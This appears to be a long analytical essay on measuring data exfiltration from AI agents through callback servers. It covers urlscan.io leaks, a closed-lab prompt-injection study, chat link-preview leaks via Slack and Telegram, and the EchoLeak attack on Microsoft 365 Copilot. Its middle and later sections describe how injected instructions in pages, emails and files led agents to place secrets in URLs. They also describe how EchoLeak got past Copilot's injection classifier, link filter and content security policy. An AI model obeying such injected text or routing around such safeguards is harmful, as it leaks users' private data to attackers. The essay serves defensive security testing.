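GitHub's warning to the affected customers in February 2022 prompted Fabian Bräunlein, co-founder of the security firm Positive Security, to look for other private links on urlscan.io. He published his report, *URLscan.io's SOAR spot*, in November 2022. SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) software carries out a fixed series of steps when, for example, a suspicious email arrives.

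According to Ducklin's *Public URL scanning tools*, Bräunlein's searches could find password reset links, API keys, PayPal invoices, shared Google Drive documents and DocuSign requests to sign contracts. Many of these links work for anyone who has them, so a person who finds one in a public report may not need a password.

Positive Security then investigated how the links had reached urlscan.io. According to PortSwigger's *Urlscan.io API unwittingly leaks sensitive URLs, data*, the researchers collected email addresses from the exposed data, sent them unique links, and checked whether those links also appeared on urlscan.io. The results suggested that security tools were taking links from incoming mail and submitting them as public scans. This was effectively a test with planted URLs, except that the researchers were looking for the scanners.

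Positive Security also wrote to many of the people whose addresses it had found, but only one organisation replied. That organisation had sent an employee a DocuSign link to a work contract and traced the leak to a misconfigured SOAR system. The reply confirms the cause in only one case, so the unique links are the main evidence that the problem was widespread.

An attacker could use such a system to take over accounts. The attacker requests a password reset for someone else's account, the website emails a link to the owner, and the owner's security tool publishes it on urlscan.io. The attacker can then find the link there and choose a new password without the owner clicking anything.

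Positive Security reported its findings to urlscan.io in July 2022. Later that month, urlscan.io released a new version with clearer visibility settings. It also published advice on choosing between public, unlisted and private scans, contacted customers who had submitted many public scans, and added rules for deleting results. Its chief executive, Johannes Gilger, told PortSwigger that such a platform "will always carry the risk of unintended information disclosure".

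Links were still leaking in January 2026, when Pulse Security found invoices and patients' medical documents through urlscan.io. It also retrieved a list of shortened OneDrive links from AlienVault OTX, another security database. Some links to password-sharing sites had leaked as well, but most were single-use links that someone or something had already opened, so they no longer exposed the data.

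Ramadan and colleagues collected about 6.09 million URLs from five public sources in early 2025 and flagged 12,331 as potential leaks, including 26 working password reset links. In small manual checks, roughly 10% to 15% of the flagged URLs in most categories were false alarms. They later revisited 2,000 of the flagged URLs and found that 38% were still publicly reachable after 75 days.

urlscan.io accounted for 63.5% of the potential leaks that Ramadan and colleagues found, but also for about 90% of the URLs they collected. Its rate was about 0.14%, compared with about 1.1% for VirusTotal, a similar service. The researchers used different searches for each source and often looked for types of site that handle sensitive data, so neither figure is a good estimate for the service as a whole.

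In *LEAKYLINKS*, Mustafa, Rautenstrauch and colleagues collected URLs from the public feeds of six scanning services, so they did not have to choose search terms. They gathered 2,286,501 different URLs over about three weeks in late 2025. Their system visited about 333,000 of them and flagged 4,417 pages as containing private information. The researchers checked 300 of these pages by hand and confirmed private information in 291. One was a visa application that displayed passport details and still had working edit controls.

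Mustafa and colleagues think many of the links came from systems that check incoming email. Some links contained words such as "mail" or "click", and others had been rewritten by Safe Links. The researchers cannot be certain, because only the scanning services can identify who submitted a URL, and people also submit links by hand.

Cloudflare's URL scanner appears to leak less since the researchers reported leaks to the company after a pilot study. The share of its published URLs that contained more than a bare domain fell from about 20% to 1.7%, and they believe their report was the reason. urlscan.io told the researchers that its filters do not stop all leaks and that it plans to detect sensitive URLs automatically.

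These services could make every scan private, but Mustafa suggests in an interview with Theobald (2026), *When Security Becomes a Risk Factor*, that public feeds advertise how fast and thorough a service is and help others learn about suspicious sites. The researchers estimate that hiding just the sensitive links would remove only about 0.24% of the published URLs.

Publishing a link can also bring many visitors to a callback server. Mustafa and colleagues submitted links to their own decoy pages to all six services and ignored the first visit to each, which they assumed came from the service itself. They recorded 2,710 further visits from hundreds of addresses. Links that looked sensitive did not attract noticeably more visits than ordinary ones. About 38% of the visits came from addresses that AlienVault users had reported as suspicious, though the researchers stress that this does not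 prove malicious intent.

If a company's gateway submits a planted URL to one of these services, the tester may receive callbacks from strangers who never had access to the mailbox. If the assistant has already filled in a template URL with the canary value, each visitor could send that value to the tester again, and anyone reading the public feed could see it. If the URL contained a real password, the gateway would have made it public by submitting the URL.

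## Control runs in a closed laboratory test of a web-reading agent

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested an AI agent that summarises web pages. They ran the test entirely on local systems, which gateways, scanners and crawlers couldn't reach. The agent sent a request to the researchers' callback server in most runs with a malicious page, but in none of the control runs, which used harmless pages. Lan and colleagues conclude that outgoing traffic is "a high signal-to-noise indicator" of a leak. That is true in their laboratory, largely because its closed design kept out requests from other sources.

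### The agent and its two servers

The agent was a Python program built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight language model from Alibaba. The user always asked it to summarise a page. The program fetched the page and put its title, description, body and link text into the model's context, which also held an API key that stood in for a secret. The model could then write a reply or make web requests of its own.

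One server generated the malicious pages. Each page contained an instruction, worded as a routine requirement, to make a web request with the user's API key in the query, so the planted URL was a template URL. A second server, the collector, acted as the attacker's server and recorded the requests it received.

Keeping the page server separate from the collector was sensible because the agent fetched every page automatically, before the model had chosen any action. If the collector had also hosted the pages, it would have logged these fetches, and every control run would have produced a callback.

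Lan and colleagues put the instruction in four different parts of the page. They sent the agent to the page either directly or through redirects, and asked for the key either in one request or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 configurations (4 × 2 × 2) 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The attack was deliberately easy, with the key in plain view and a system prompt that explained only how to make requests. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested the same model with a policy that forbade sending the secret anywhere except one trusted site. Ten plainly worded types of attack succeeded in 10% of trials overall. Disguised requests, such as one that presented the secret as a required checksum, succeeded in 62.5%. The two tests differ in too many ways to say what accounts for the gap between their results, but success rates clearly depend a great deal on the set-up.

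### Any request, or a request with the key

The collector received at least one request in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%). Lan and colleagues report that in 95% of successful attacks the agent's written reply looked harmless, so a tester who read only the replies would have missed nearly all of those attacks.

The figure of 423 counts every run in which a request arrived, whatever the request contained. A separate measure, Leak@k, is the share of runs in which the key, or any part of it, appears in the first k requests. The published rates for each configuration correspond to the following numbers of runs:

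| How the instruction asked for the key | Runs | Any request arrived | Key or part of it in the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one request | 240 | 238 | 232 |
| In four pieces | 240 | 185 | 63 |
| Total | 480 | 423 | 295 |

The two measures nearly agreed when the agent had to send the whole key at once. But in 122 of the runs where it had to send the key in pieces, the agent made a request and the first one contained no recognised part of the key. This is odd, because each piece is part of the key and the definition counts any part. Perhaps the model often sent empty or wrong values, in which case some of these "successful" attacks may have leaked nothing. Or perhaps the scoring program failed to recognise the pieces. Lan and colleagues don't give enough detail to tell.

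The 95% figure has a related weakness because it seems to count any request as a success. It would then cover about 402 of the 423 runs, including some in which the key may never have been leaked.

The results for attacks that send the key in pieces also contain a definite error. Lan and colleagues report a Leak@1 of 0.263 and a Leak@3 of 0.158. The first three requests include the first, so every run that counts towards Leak@1 must also count towards Leak@3, and Leak@3 cannot be lower. The reported rates correspond to 63 and 38 runs, so at least 25 runs are missing from the Leak@3 count. The program may have calculated Leak@3 only from runs with three or more requests. The claim that splitting the key cuts Leak@3 by 84% has no sound basis, and the claimed 73% cut in Leak@1 is doubtful if the program missed pieces.

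The choice of key could also make a harmless request look like a leak. The paper's example key is `SECRET_API_KEY_12345`, and one of its four pieces, `PI_K`, also appears in `[API_KEY]`, the label that marks the gap in the example instruction's URL. If an agent copied the URL without filling the gap, its request would contain `PI_K` and could pass for a partial leak. Nothing in the results indicates that this happened, but a random canary value would have ruled it out. The four pieces also cover only the first 16 of the key's 20 characters, so an attacker who received all of them would still not have the whole key.

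### How much 120 quiet runs can rule out

Lan and colleagues made 120 control runs with harmless pages. The collector received nothing, and they report a false positive rate of 0%. But if the true rate were 1%, there would still be about a 30% chance of seeing no false positives in 120 runs. An upper bound on the true rate would be more informative than the observed 0%.

Suppose every control run has the same probability p of producing a spurious callback, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing none in 120 runs is (1 − p)^120. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

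(1 − p)^120 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/120) ≈ 0.0247

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. The rule of three, a common shortcut that divides 3 by the number of runs, gives nearly the same answer (3/120 = 2.5%).

The usual error bar, about two standard errors either side of the observed rate, does not work when that rate is zero. The standard error of a rate r over n runs is √(r(1 − r)/n), so the error bar has no width when r is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) warns that this falsely suggests certainty and recommends alternatives for small tests, such as the Wilson interval. The upper end of that interval for 0 in 120 is 3.1%, a little higher than 2.5% because a two-sided 95% interval splits its 5% error between the two ends.

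Either limit is low enough to support the main result. At a background rate of 2.5%, about 12 of the 480 attack runs would have a spurious callback, and the collector received requests in 423. The same control would be of little use in a test with callbacks in 4 of 200 attack runs, because a 2.5% background rate would produce about 5. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 control runs without a callback, and 0.1% requires about 3,000.

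All of this assumes that the runs are independent, which is questionable if they reuse a few pages. Lan and colleagues do not say how many different harmless pages they used. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, shows how much independence can matter. Leong looked for a particular warning sign in 141 successful attacks and never found it. If the attacks are independent, the upper limit on how often the sign occurs is 2.65%. But the attacks came from only nine distinct groups of scenarios, and counting each group once raises the limit to 29.9%.

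That is the most cautious option, since runs within a group can still vary. But repeating a page many times gives little information about other pages. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026), a study of browser agents, therefore presents its intervals as covering only the variation between runs on one fixed set of pages.

### What the control pages contained

A more serious problem is that the control runs may have been unable to produce a callback. Lan and colleagues describe the control pages as free of adversarial content, but do not say whether the pages included the collector's URL. On the malicious pages, the URL was part of the instruction, so removing the instruction probably removed the URL too. If so, the agent could not have learned the address, and a count of zero was almost inevitable. Another 12,000 runs of this kind would lower the statistical limit to about 0.02%, but would not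 show how often something fetches the URL in the background.

To measure background fetching, a tester has to keep the planted URL and remove only the malicious instruction. For example, the control page could include the collector's address as an ordinary link. An agent that tends to open links would produce some callbacks in the control runs, which the tester could compare with those from the attack runs.

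Even this version would have missed the email gateways, chat apps and crawlers that cause most false callbacks elsewhere, because the closed set-up had none of them. Testers of a deployed product need control runs in the environment where it operates.

A separate study by Leong, *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), has a similar gap. It tested whether agents would store a malicious instruction and later email a document to an attacker, but its control runs included neither the attacker's address nor the document. Leong therefore treats these runs as a check that the scoring program raises no false alarms on an ordinary task, not as a measure of how often it would flag a harmless email that resembles an attack.

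Resemblance matters because attacks often involve steps that are also part of normal work. In the memory study, Leong built a detector for sessions in which the agent looks something up in its memory and then sends a message. It separated successful from failed attacks almost perfectly. But agents also look things up before sending legitimate emails, and the pattern appeared in between 24.7% and 57.6% of harmless sessions. Leong withdrew an earlier recommendation to use the detector as a first filter. Opening a link is at least as ordinary as sending an email, so the harmless pages in a control should give the agent some reason to open one.

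### How other evaluations count a leak

Rahman and Kim include a control run in every trial. The agent reads a clean page and a poisoned version, and the attack counts as successful only if the agent keeps the secret in the clean run and leaks it in the poisoned one. This excludes cases where the agent would have given away the secret anyway. Their tools only record what the agent tries to send, so no outside program can add a request. They acknowledge that a false positive rate of zero is "near-definitional" for a filter that looks for a made-up secret that never appears in harmless text.

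Other researchers rely more on strict rules for what counts as a leak. In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran coding agents 1,920 times on software projects containing malicious code. They placed a callback server inside each isolated test environment and counted a leak only if a request contained the expected secret, so a stray request would not have affected their results. However, in this kind of attack the secret can also leak because the agent ran a poisoned test file at the user's request. In that case, a callback proves that data escaped, but not that the model obeyed an injected instruction.

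*Trojan Horse* (2026) describes a similar test in which the attacker receives stolen data by email. The scoring program counts a leak only if the data matches a planted secret and the timestamp falls within the agent's run. A time limit would exclude many of the delayed repeat visits that antivirus services make, but could also exclude a slow leak.

Some testing tools have a looser rule. Chhabria, in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web-Browsing Agents*, explains that the security tool Promptfoo fails an agent that makes any request to the tracking address. *IPI-proxy* (2026) presents a tool that likewise treats a callback as confirmed exfiltration. This tool adds the malicious text to pages on their way to the agent, so a crawler that visits the original site never sees the planted URL. Security software that can read the agent's traffic might still request that URL.

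On the open web, a test's result can depend entirely on which callbacks count as successes. *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) describes a test in which a personal website contained hidden instructions for AI agents to open a URL containing a code for the prompt and the agent's own name. The server received 48 outside requests in 11 days. None contained both values, but a rule that counts any callback would have recorded 48 apparent successes.

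OpenAI's GPTBot sent the code several times, with the name blank or with the placeholder still in it. The write-up treats this as the bot following the instruction, but it is weak evidence that any model obeyed the text, because a crawler that copied the URL from the page could have sent the same requests. ByteDance's crawler was clearly copying the URL, because two of its requests included stray punctuation from the surrounding code.

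### Zero leaks when the agent had no chance to leak

Attack runs can also produce a misleading count of zero leaks. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, Leong found that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent the document to the attacker in 40 runs each. But the user had asked only for a draft, and the models sent almost no email to anyone. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send it, they leaked in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively.

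*The Agent Clicks Approve* has a good way to tell whether a defence that blocks requests worked or the agent never tried to make one. Besides counting completed attacks, it reports how many runs had at least one blocked request. In one set of experiments, it also excludes 16 of 93 attempts because the browser failed to start. Including them would have made a software fault look like resistance to the attack.

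Lan and colleagues' tests of defences include a zero result that needs this kind of check. With a filter that blocks random-looking values in URLs, the collector received nothing in 30 runs. But the model also made no attempts to leak data in those runs, whereas it had tried in every run without the filter. A filter that acts after the model has written a request should not change how often the model tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values when such monitoring is active, but their description of the filter includes nothing that would reveal it to the model.

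The paper's example key should not have triggered the filter. Its Shannon entropy, a measure of randomness, is about 3.85 bits per character, and the filter blocks only values above 4.0. If the test used that key, a fault in the set-up or in how the program counted attempts seems a more likely explanation. Sending a harmless request to the collector with the filter on would have shown whether anything could still get through.

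## Chat link previews that deliver an agent's secrets

A chat app's preview bot can deliver an AI agent's secrets to an attacker before anyone clicks a link. The risk depends largely on how the app builds previews and whether anyone has turned them off for the agent's messages.

### How an app builds a preview

Slack documents its bots in some detail. Suppose someone posts the planted URL from the mailbox example in a channel:

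1. Slack finds the URL in the message. The URL needs to begin with `http://` or `https://`, or Slack will not preview it.
2. A Slack server requests the page. The program that does this identifies itself as Slackbot-LinkExpanding.
3. The program looks for tags that websites add for this purpose, which give the page's title, description and picture.
4. If the tags name an image, video or audio file, the program fetches that as well.
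5. Slack shows the result under the message.

Any data in the URL reaches the website's owner in step 2, before the preview appears. A user can remove the preview from the message afterwards, but that does not undo the request.

In some other apps, the sender's or recipient's device fetches the page. The callback then comes from that person's internet connection, and a tester could easily mistake it for a click.

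Slack may request a URL even if no preview appears. According to Slack, its servers "must fetch every URL in a message" to find out whether it leads to text or media. Slack's *Share links and set preview preferences* lists several reasons a preview may not appear. For example, the page may have no preview data, which Slack can only discover by fetching the page. Slack also shows no preview if a message contains more than five links, or if someone shared the same link in the same conversation within the past hour.

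Slack's 30-minute cache, which all Slack customers share, can hide a leak from the tester. If a tester repeats a run within that time and the agent leaks the same canary value, the URL will be identical and the callback server may receive nothing. Using a new canary value for every run avoids this problem.

Testers cannot keep Slack's bots away with a robots.txt file, which websites use to ask crawlers to stay out. Slack ignores these files, partly because it regards its bots as acting on behalf of a human. That reasoning is weaker when an agent posts the link, since perhaps no human chose to share it.

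### The same visitor with and without a leak

In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, on his blog Embrace The Red, security researcher Johann Rehberger gives an example of a harmless visit. He had a short program post a static link to his own website in Slack, and his log recorded a visit from Slackbot-LinkExpanding. He then describes how a web page could instruct a chatbot to write a link containing the first message of its conversation. Slack would fetch that link in the same way.

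In the mailbox example, suppose the assistant also posts summaries of new mail in Slack. The callback server might record either of these requests:

- `/offer?ref=` from Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0
- `/offer?ref=4be19c07d2a84f31` from Slackbot-LinkExpanding 1.0

An assistant that lists an email's links exactly as written would cause the request with the empty gap, and it has arguably done its job. Only the request with the canary value is a leak, though both requests could have the same source address and user agent.

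The log does not record who posted the link, but the channel's history usually does. If the message came from the assistant's account, the assistant wrote the canary value into a link and Slack sent the value out. If an employee posted the link, they may have copied it from something else the assistant wrote, such as a private reply. In that case, the assistant still obeyed the injected instruction, but the data might have stayed inside the company if the employee had not posted the link.

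Small differences in how the model writes the link can also affect the result. Slack never previews a link whose visible label is part of the URL. If the model labels the long link `k7f3.tester.example`, no preview will appear, and Slack's documentation does not make clear whether the server still fetches the page. The same model might omit the label in the next run. Rehberger also notes that an attacker can hide the stolen data from users by encoding it as invisible characters, which a plain search of the log would miss too.

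### Anthropic's Slack connector

The best-documented case involves Anthropic's Slack MCP server, a connector that lets an agent read and post Slack messages. It uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to other software, and was published as an example for developers. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* reports that the server did not turn off previews for the messages an agent posted.

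Rehberger demonstrated the attack with two Anthropic products. In one case, a developer asks Claude Code, a coding agent, to analyse a source file that contains instructions in invisible characters. The agent reads a nearby settings file, takes an API key from it and posts a message in Slack with a link containing the key. In the other, a user asks the Claude Desktop app to summarise a document and post the summary for colleagues. The document contains instructions to copy the latest message from one channel into a link and post it in a private channel. Rehberger's web server then receives a request from Slackbot-LinkExpanding with the message in the query string.

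Slack's server contacts the outside website even when only a few people are in the channel. A company can restrict the connector to a single private channel, but that doesn't make it safe to let the agent post without asking for approval.

According to Rehberger, most AI systems ask for the user's approval before using a connector, though he suspects that many people turn this off over time. If it is still on, the attack works only if the user approves a message containing a strange link.

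One leak can also produce several callbacks. When the link led to an image, Rehberger saw requests from three Slack bots: Slackbot-LinkExpanding, a general-purpose bot called Slackbot, and Slack-ImgProxy, which fetches and stores images. A tester who counts each request as a separate leak would count this one at least three times.

Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 27 May 2025, and Anthropic archived the server two days later. He does not know whether his report was the reason. Anthropic had no plans to fix security flaws in the connectors it had retired and agreed that he could publish his findings.

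People were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week, and Rehberger estimates from this that there could be tens of thousands of vulnerable installations. That is possible, but one computer can download the same package many times, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Some installations will also have had no access to secrets.

The flaw has an entry in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, although Rehberger did not expect Anthropic to publish one. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates the entry to 2 July 2025 in *CVE-2025-34072* (2025). *Anthropic Slack MCP Server Data Exfiltration via Link Unfurling*, an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, credits Rehberger and lists all default deployments as affected.

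The entry rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical", while Rehberger gave it 7.5. The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which calculates a number from answers to a fixed set of questions. In its answers, VulnCheck said that the attack needs no action from any user and could seriously damage the integrity and availability of other systems.

Both answers are debatable. In each demonstration, a user first asked the agent to read the malicious file. The preview only sends data out, so any damage to other systems would have to come later, for instance through a stolen API key. Rating the flaw as serious still seems right, because an agent with access to passwords could leak them through an ordinary Slack message. The score does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

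### Turning previews off

Rehberger's fix adds `unfurl_links: false` and `unfurl_media: false` to the parts of the connector that post messages and replies. When he tested it, Slack no longer unfurled the links.

The connector needs both settings set to false, which Slack confirms stops it from crawling the link. The first setting covers pages that are mainly text, and the second covers images, video and audio. Turning off only one would probably still let the request through, because Slack has to fetch a URL to find out which kind it is.

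Slack's documentation is confusing about what happens when a developer omits the settings. It says that Slack previews all links in messages from users and apps by default, but one of its examples says that a plain link to a text page will not unfurl. In Rehberger's 2024 test, Slack did fetch a plain link posted without either setting. Setting both explicitly is therefore safer.

The settings apply to one message at a time, so the connector's code should add them to every message. If the model can choose them, an attacker could use injected text to get it to turn previews back on. Developers could easily overlook the function for editing messages, which Slack's security guide also mentions. An agent might post a harmless message with previews off and later edit it to add a malicious link.

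The guide also recommends keeping a list of approved domains, so that the app can block or report links to any other domain, and telling the model not to put private data in URLs. Slack describes the instruction to the model as "not a complete solution". It is the weakest measure because injected text works by getting a model to disregard such instructions.

Slack users can turn off previews in their own preferences, but this probably doesn't protect against leaks. Slack describes the setting as a way to avoid seeing previews and does not say that it stops Slack's servers from fetching links. To prevent a leak, one person's setting would also have to apply to links that an agent posts for a whole channel.

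With previews off, the link is still in the chat, and anyone who clicks it sends the data to the attacker, as in the first attack on Shortwave. The settings make the attack harder but do not stop the agent from obeying injected text.

### PromptArmor's public test

Rehberger studied one connector. In February 2026, PromptArmor, a security company, invited the public to test their own combinations of agent and chat app at AITextRisk.com to find out which others had the same problem.

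A visitor messaged an agent through a chat app and tried to get it to reply with a link to the test site that contained some data. If the app fetched the link, the request and its data appeared in a log on the site. The user-agent string could identify the preview bot but not the AI agent that had written the link, so visitors "claimed" their log entries and stated which agent they had used. They could also report combinations of agent and app that had produced no preview.

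PromptArmor charted the most common preview bots and the combinations of agent and chat app that visitors reported as risky or safe. According to the accompanying article, OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can message through chat apps, is exposed by default on Telegram. Apostol's *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* also lists Microsoft Teams with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, and Slack with certain bots.

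The only combination that PromptArmor's article itself describes as safe is OpenClaw on Telegram with previews turned off. The same agent and app can therefore be risky or safe depending on one setting, as with Anthropic's connector:

| Agent and app | Preview setting | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with Anthropic's Slack MCP server | Default | Leaked | Embrace The Red |
| Claude with Anthropic's Slack MCP server | Both settings off | No preview | Embrace The Red |
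| OpenClaw on Telegram | Default | Leaked | PromptArmor |
| OpenClaw on Telegram | Off | No data sent | PromptArmor |
| Copilot Studio in Microsoft Teams | Not stated | Leaked | Apostol, from PromptArmor's results |

A chart that lists only the agent and the app leaves out the setting that determines the result, so two visitors could correctly report opposite results for the same agent and app.

The test also covered only part of the attack. It checked whether apps preview links that agents write, so a result is weak evidence of how easily a hidden instruction in an email or document could make an agent write one. An agent that resists nearly all injected text could still appear risky because its owner asked it directly for the link.

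### Why the busiest app may not be the riskiest

It is tempting to read a chart of the most common preview bots as a ranking of risk. But an app's share of the fetches depends on how many people tested it as well as how often it leaked. If n is the number of attempts with an app and r is the proportion that led to a fetch, app A's share in a comparison with app B is:

n_A × r_A / (n_A × r_A + n_B × r_B)

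Suppose visitors make 1,000 attempts with app A and 20% lead to a fetch, while they make 50 attempts with app B and 90% lead to a fetch. The site records 200 fetches from A and 45 from B. App A accounts for about 82% of the fetches, even though an attempt with app B is 4.5 times as likely to cause one.

PromptArmor could not calculate true leak rates from its log, because an attempt that causes no fetch leaves no entry. Reports of safe combinations only partly fill this gap, since people may be more likely to report a leak than a test where nothing happened. Suppose 100 people try the same combination and it leaks for 50 of them. If 40% of those 50 claim their log entries and 10% of the others report that nothing happened, the site will have 20 reports of a leak and 5 of no leak, which gives an apparent leak rate of 80% instead of the true 50%.

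Slack can send several bots to one link, which would inflate its number of fetches compared with an app that sends only one. Its cache could also lower the number, because Slack might fetch the link only once if two visitors' agents happened to write the same sample data into it within half an hour.

Some fetches may have involved no agent, because a visitor who pasted the test link into Slack would have triggered the same bot. Even data in the link would not prove that an agent wrote it, since a visitor could have typed the data in or copied a completed link from another chat. In a private test, the tester can look up who posted the message, but PromptArmor had to rely on what strangers told it, and its article does not describe any check on their claims.

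Reports of no preview are even harder to interpret. The app may have previews turned off, or the agent may have refused to write the link or written it in a form the app does not preview. A visitor who looked only at the chat window could also have missed a request that was in the log.

For these reasons, the test is good evidence that the problem extends well beyond one Slack connector, but it doesn't reliably show which combination is worst. To compare leak rates, PromptArmor would have needed to run every combination a fixed number of times, with a new URL for each attempt, and record the settings and the agent's reply. The result for OpenClaw on Telegram is more reliable than most because it doesn't depend on the volunteers; OpenClaw's own documentation confirms that previews were on by default.

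### Defaults since the reports

That documentation comes with version 2026.2.25, whose number suggests a release in late February 2026. Users could already turn previews off with `channels.telegram.linkPreview: false`, but they had to know about the setting. Telegram lets bots send messages without previews, so OpenClaw's developers could have turned them off by default without any change by Telegram.

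Slack's page on unfurling once contained no warning about AI. It now suggests that developers consider turning previews off for messages from a language model, and it links to the security guide. Previews are still on by default for messages from both users and apps. Slack added the warning well after the risk was public. In August 2024, *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* (Willison, 2024) drew attention to Rehberger's first article and noted that Discord also fetches links.

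Slack now has its own MCP server, which people can use from Claude, Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor. It can send messages to any type of Slack conversation. In its overview of the server, Slack warns about combining it with other connectors but does not mention link previews. Companies that replaced Anthropic's connector with this one may therefore still have the problem.

PromptArmor would like chat apps to offer preview settings for individual channels, so that a company could turn previews off wherever an agent posts. This would protect the company even if the agent's developer forgot to turn them off for each message.

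*Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes a related problem in a Microsoft agent that could send email to its user's own inbox without approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, and opening an email could send private data to an attacker. Turning off link previews in a chat app would not prevent this, because the request happens when the user opens the email. Researchers also showed, in an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, that attackers could misuse the Teams preview service itself.

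Before testing an agent in any chat app, it helps to post a fresh static URL through the agent's connector, with the settings the agent will use. If the preview bot fetches the URL, a link written by the agent could leak data without a click. If it doesn't, a lack of callbacks in a later run is only weak evidence that the agent ignored the injected text, and the tester will have to read the agent's messages to check.

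## Microsoft 365 Copilot and fetches made by Microsoft's own servers

A preview service can deliver stolen data even if nobody posts a link in a chat. In an attack called EchoLeak, the victim's browser passed the attacker's URL to a Microsoft Teams service, which fetched it. The callback therefore came from Microsoft's network, which also sends many harmless callbacks when testers plant URLs in company mailboxes.

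The EchoLeak attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats. Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025 and made it public that June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim's researchers built the attack.

### From an email to an image link

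The attacker sends an employee one email, which the employee doesn't have to open. The attack can begin only when Copilot retrieves the email to answer a question from the employee. To make this more likely, the researchers wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as staff leave, and repeated the attack instructions in each. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate. A tester who sees no callback should therefore check whether Copilot retrieved the email.

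Microsoft uses a classifier to keep prompt injection away from the model. The email got past it by addressing its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. The instructions were to put the most sensitive information available into a web address on the attacker's server. The email also told the recipient never to refer to it, so that Copilot's answer would not reveal where the instructions came from.

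Copilot also strips links to outside websites from its answers. Its filter caught links written the usual way in Markdown, the formatting language Copilot uses, but not links written in another form that puts the address on a separate line. A user still had to click such a link, so the researchers had Copilot write an image instead. A browser tries to load images as soon as it displays an answer.

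In the mailbox example, Copilot would add the canary value to the planted URL and use the result as an image address. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would see what looked like a broken image, with no sign that data had left the company.

### An approved server that fetches outside URLs

At first, the browser blocked the request for the image. Copilot's web page has a content security policy that lists the sites the browser may load images from, and the attacker's site was not on the list.

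The list had about 30 entries, nearly all for Microsoft's own services. Some covered every subdomain of a site, such as Bing, SharePoint or Teams. The researchers looked for an approved site that would fetch an outside URL. A SharePoint function did this, but only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. They then found a Teams service that did the same without an invitation. The image's address now began with a Teams host name, which the policy allowed, and carried the attacker's URL as a parameter. The browser sent its request to Teams, which then contacted the attacker's server.

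The content security policy worked as designed here. It controls which sites the browser contacts but has no effect on what those sites do next. Server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets someone else's server to make a request of the attacker's choosing, is an old web attack, but using an email to get an AI assistant to start one was new.

Teams uses this service to load images during normal use. According to a forum answer in *Unable to load images in Link Unfurling Card* (2025), it retrieves and caches external images for link previews. ruhancomh (2024) found in *Image Gateway in html messages in Webclient fails to load images* that it also loads images in chat messages that an app has posted.

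### The log on the attacker's server

Reddy and Gujral write that the attacker's log would show a request from either Microsoft's servers or the victim's IP address, but they worked from public reports and did not reproduce the attack. The researchers who developed the attack used Teams because the browser would not contact the attacker directly, so a request from the victim's address is hard to reconcile with their method. Ravia says the SharePoint function makes the request on the client's behalf and that the Teams service had the same result.

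Earlier research also suggests that the fetches would come from a Microsoft address. *MS Teams* (2021), by the security firm Positive Security, found that Microsoft's servers generated Teams previews and fetched their pictures, which kept users' IP addresses from outside websites. The firm found a way around this on Android, but that flaw seemed to be fixed by December 2021.

Such a request can look ordinary in a log. In *Phishing Simulator report showing bots* (neilcarden, 2020), a phishing tester asks about a visit from 52.114.75.71 with a user agent containing "SkypeUriPreview". Another user tested it and replied that Skype or Teams makes such visits automatically to build previews. That is a good explanation for a static link in a phishing test. Ravia does not print the log from EchoLeak, so its user agent may have been different, but a tester could easily dismiss that request as an automatic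 preview too.

Suppose a tester tries an EchoLeak-style attack on a company that uses Microsoft 365, and the callback server records these requests:

| Time | Request | Source network | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | `/offer?ref=` | Microsoft | Safe Links checks the email before delivery |
| 09:12:40 | `/offer?ref=` | Microsoft | An employee pastes the link into Teams, which builds a preview |
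| 14:26:09 | `/offer?ref=4be19c07d2a84f31` | Microsoft | Teams loads the image that Copilot wrote |

The first two are spurious callbacks, and the third is proof of a leak. The log does not contain the last column, so the tester has to work out the causes. If the tester discards all requests from Microsoft's network to remove those made by scanners and previews, the log will be empty and the test will appear to have found nothing.

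### Why the network's owner is a poor filter

Microsoft runs the mail scanner, the preview service and the assistant in this test, so a Microsoft-owned IP address doesn't show which of them made a request. Other companies' scanners and AI agents may also run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Filtering requests by address owner makes some sense for detecting whether a person clicked a link, since people seldom browse from a data centre, but much less for detecting whether data leaked.

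Removing only requests from known preview services would also fail, because one of these services delivered the data in EchoLeak. The tester needs to search every request for the canary value before discarding any.

The same mistake is possible with other companies' networks. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. A crafted email led the agent to visit an attacker's URL that contained data from the user's inbox. The request came from the service that ran the agent, so the user's browser and company monitoring software might not have recorded it.

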